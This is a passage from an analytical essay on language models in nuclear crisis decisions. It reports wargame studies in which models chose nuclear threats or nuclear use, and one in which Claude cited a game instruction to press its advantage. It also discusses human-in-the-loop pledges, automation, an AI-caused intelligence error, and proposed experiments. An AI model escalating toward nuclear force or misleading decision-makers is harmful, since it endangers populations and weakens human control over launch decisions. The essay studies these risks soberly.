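Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running whole games. Of their 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation. In those, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

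No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, ranging from 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% comes from how the researchers count. In Payne's study, the two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably arises because each side reacts to the other's last move and tries to win.

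The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get quite different advice. Answers also differed by country, with models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine.

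### What the games can show about governments

These experiments help in judging whether language models should advise a government. They show that a model can seem restrained in one setting and become aggressive in another, and that asking it once reveals little about how it will behave. Both findings apply only to the versions the researchers tested, so anyone who wants to use a newer model would have to repeat the tests.

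These games are much weaker evidence about what governments would do. The instructions in Payne's game pushed players towards aggression. For example, the instructions for a rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Models also lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

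He also raises the possibility that the world has been lucky and that human restraint is weaker than it looks. Luck can't explain the whole difference, because nuclear-armed rivals got through at least five serious crises without using nuclear weapons: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, the Sino-Soviet border in 1969, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil in 1999. If each crisis had carried a 95% chance of nuclear use, the odds of escaping all five would have been about one in three million, compared with 59% if the chance had been 10%. This record is consistent with a worrying level of risk, but it rules out governments behaving like the players in Payne's game.

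### Would a government let a machine launch?

AI Frontiers argues that no government will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on, and an enemy might trick it by tampering with the information it receives. But the main reason is political, because leaders don't give away the most important decision they could ever make, and dictators are even less willing to do so than elected politicians. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military sent to suppliers found none for nuclear decisions. A secret project wouldn't appear in public requests, but the political argument doesn't depend on this evidence.

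Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which Jensen and colleagues cite. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Biden and Xi made a similar statement in 2024.

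It isn't clear what all these promises mean. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that governments have no shared definition of "human control" and that several national positions remain vague. A human "in the loop" usually means that the machine can't act until a person approves, while a human "on the loop" means that it acts unless a person stops it. When there is only one minute to decide, having a human "on the loop" may in practice leave the decision to the machine.

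History also gives some reason to think that leaders may give up some control over this decision. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. The Soviet Union built its Dead Hand system out of the same fear, that an enemy might kill its leaders before they could retaliate. Eisenhower gave the authority to people, and a leader who trusts his generals may not trust software. But a government that expected to lose its leaders within minutes would have a reason to automate at least part of its response.

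Even so, AI Frontiers is probably right about launch decisions. Payne doesn't disagree, and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make launch decisions. AI Frontiers also accepts that AI can make people more likely to start a war, through arms races, mistakes and shorter decision times.

The promises don't cover the information that reaches the person in charge. In the case of the Chinese ship, a human asked the chatbot the question, sent out the report and prepared the operation. The aircraft would still have taken off even if everyone involved had obeyed a strict rule about human control.

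### When better information helps

Military AI could also calm a crisis. Lin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, suggests using AI to strengthen human oversight, and SIPRI accepts that it can improve warning of an attack. If a program quickly showed that a supposed missile was a flock of birds, it would remove the reason to fire. The Tsinghua researchers Saalman cites had a similar hope for AI in reconnaissance.

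Better information can make first use more or less likely, depending largely on what it reveals. A leader who learns that a rival's bombers are still on the ground has a reason to wait. But if that leader can also locate the rival's hidden missile launchers, the rival has more reason to fear a disarming strike, a fear Chinese researchers already describe. The same satellites can provide both kinds of information, so a state that uses them to reassure itself may also alarm its rival, which is another example of the security dilemma.

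A second AI system is also a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". In the earlier example, one independent check raised the chance that an attack was real from 5% to 33%. Now suppose that half of all false alarms fool both systems for the same reason, and that the second wrongly confirms 10% of the rest. Its agreement then raises the chance only to about 8%, but a leader who thinks the systems are independent would still believe it was 33%.

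### Evidence that would help

One of CNN's sources said that AI had produced similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The most useful evidence about errors would be the share of AI-assisted reports that agencies withdraw, the share of other reports they withdraw, and how far each mistake got before somebody noticed. Raw counts could mislead, because AI also lets analysts write more reports. If agencies withdrew AI-assisted reports no more often than others, and caught the mistakes just as early, the error about the Chinese ship would look like an ordinary mistake made with a new tool.

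To test the effect of time, researchers could give some teams of real officers AI summaries during a simulated crisis and give others the raw reports, vary the minutes available, and include a false warning. If 10% of teams without AI and 20% of teams with it acted on the warning, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably. The difficulty of recruiting that many officers may be one reason researchers so often use language models instead. Jensen and colleagues also want experts to answer their scenarios, so that they can compare models with people.

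Payne could learn more about deadlines from his game by running each scenario with and without one. He could also remove the lines that urge a player to act now, and put human players on one side.

Automation will be the hardest to observe, because armies keep their procedures secret. A government might reveal that it is automating by cutting the time it allows officers to confirm a warning, or by letting its missile defences fire without approval in peacetime. If planning papers showed that officials made these changes because they believed a rival already had, that would be strong evidence that fear of the rival's automation motivated them. If officials gave cost or staff shortages as the reason, rivalry would explain much less of the change.
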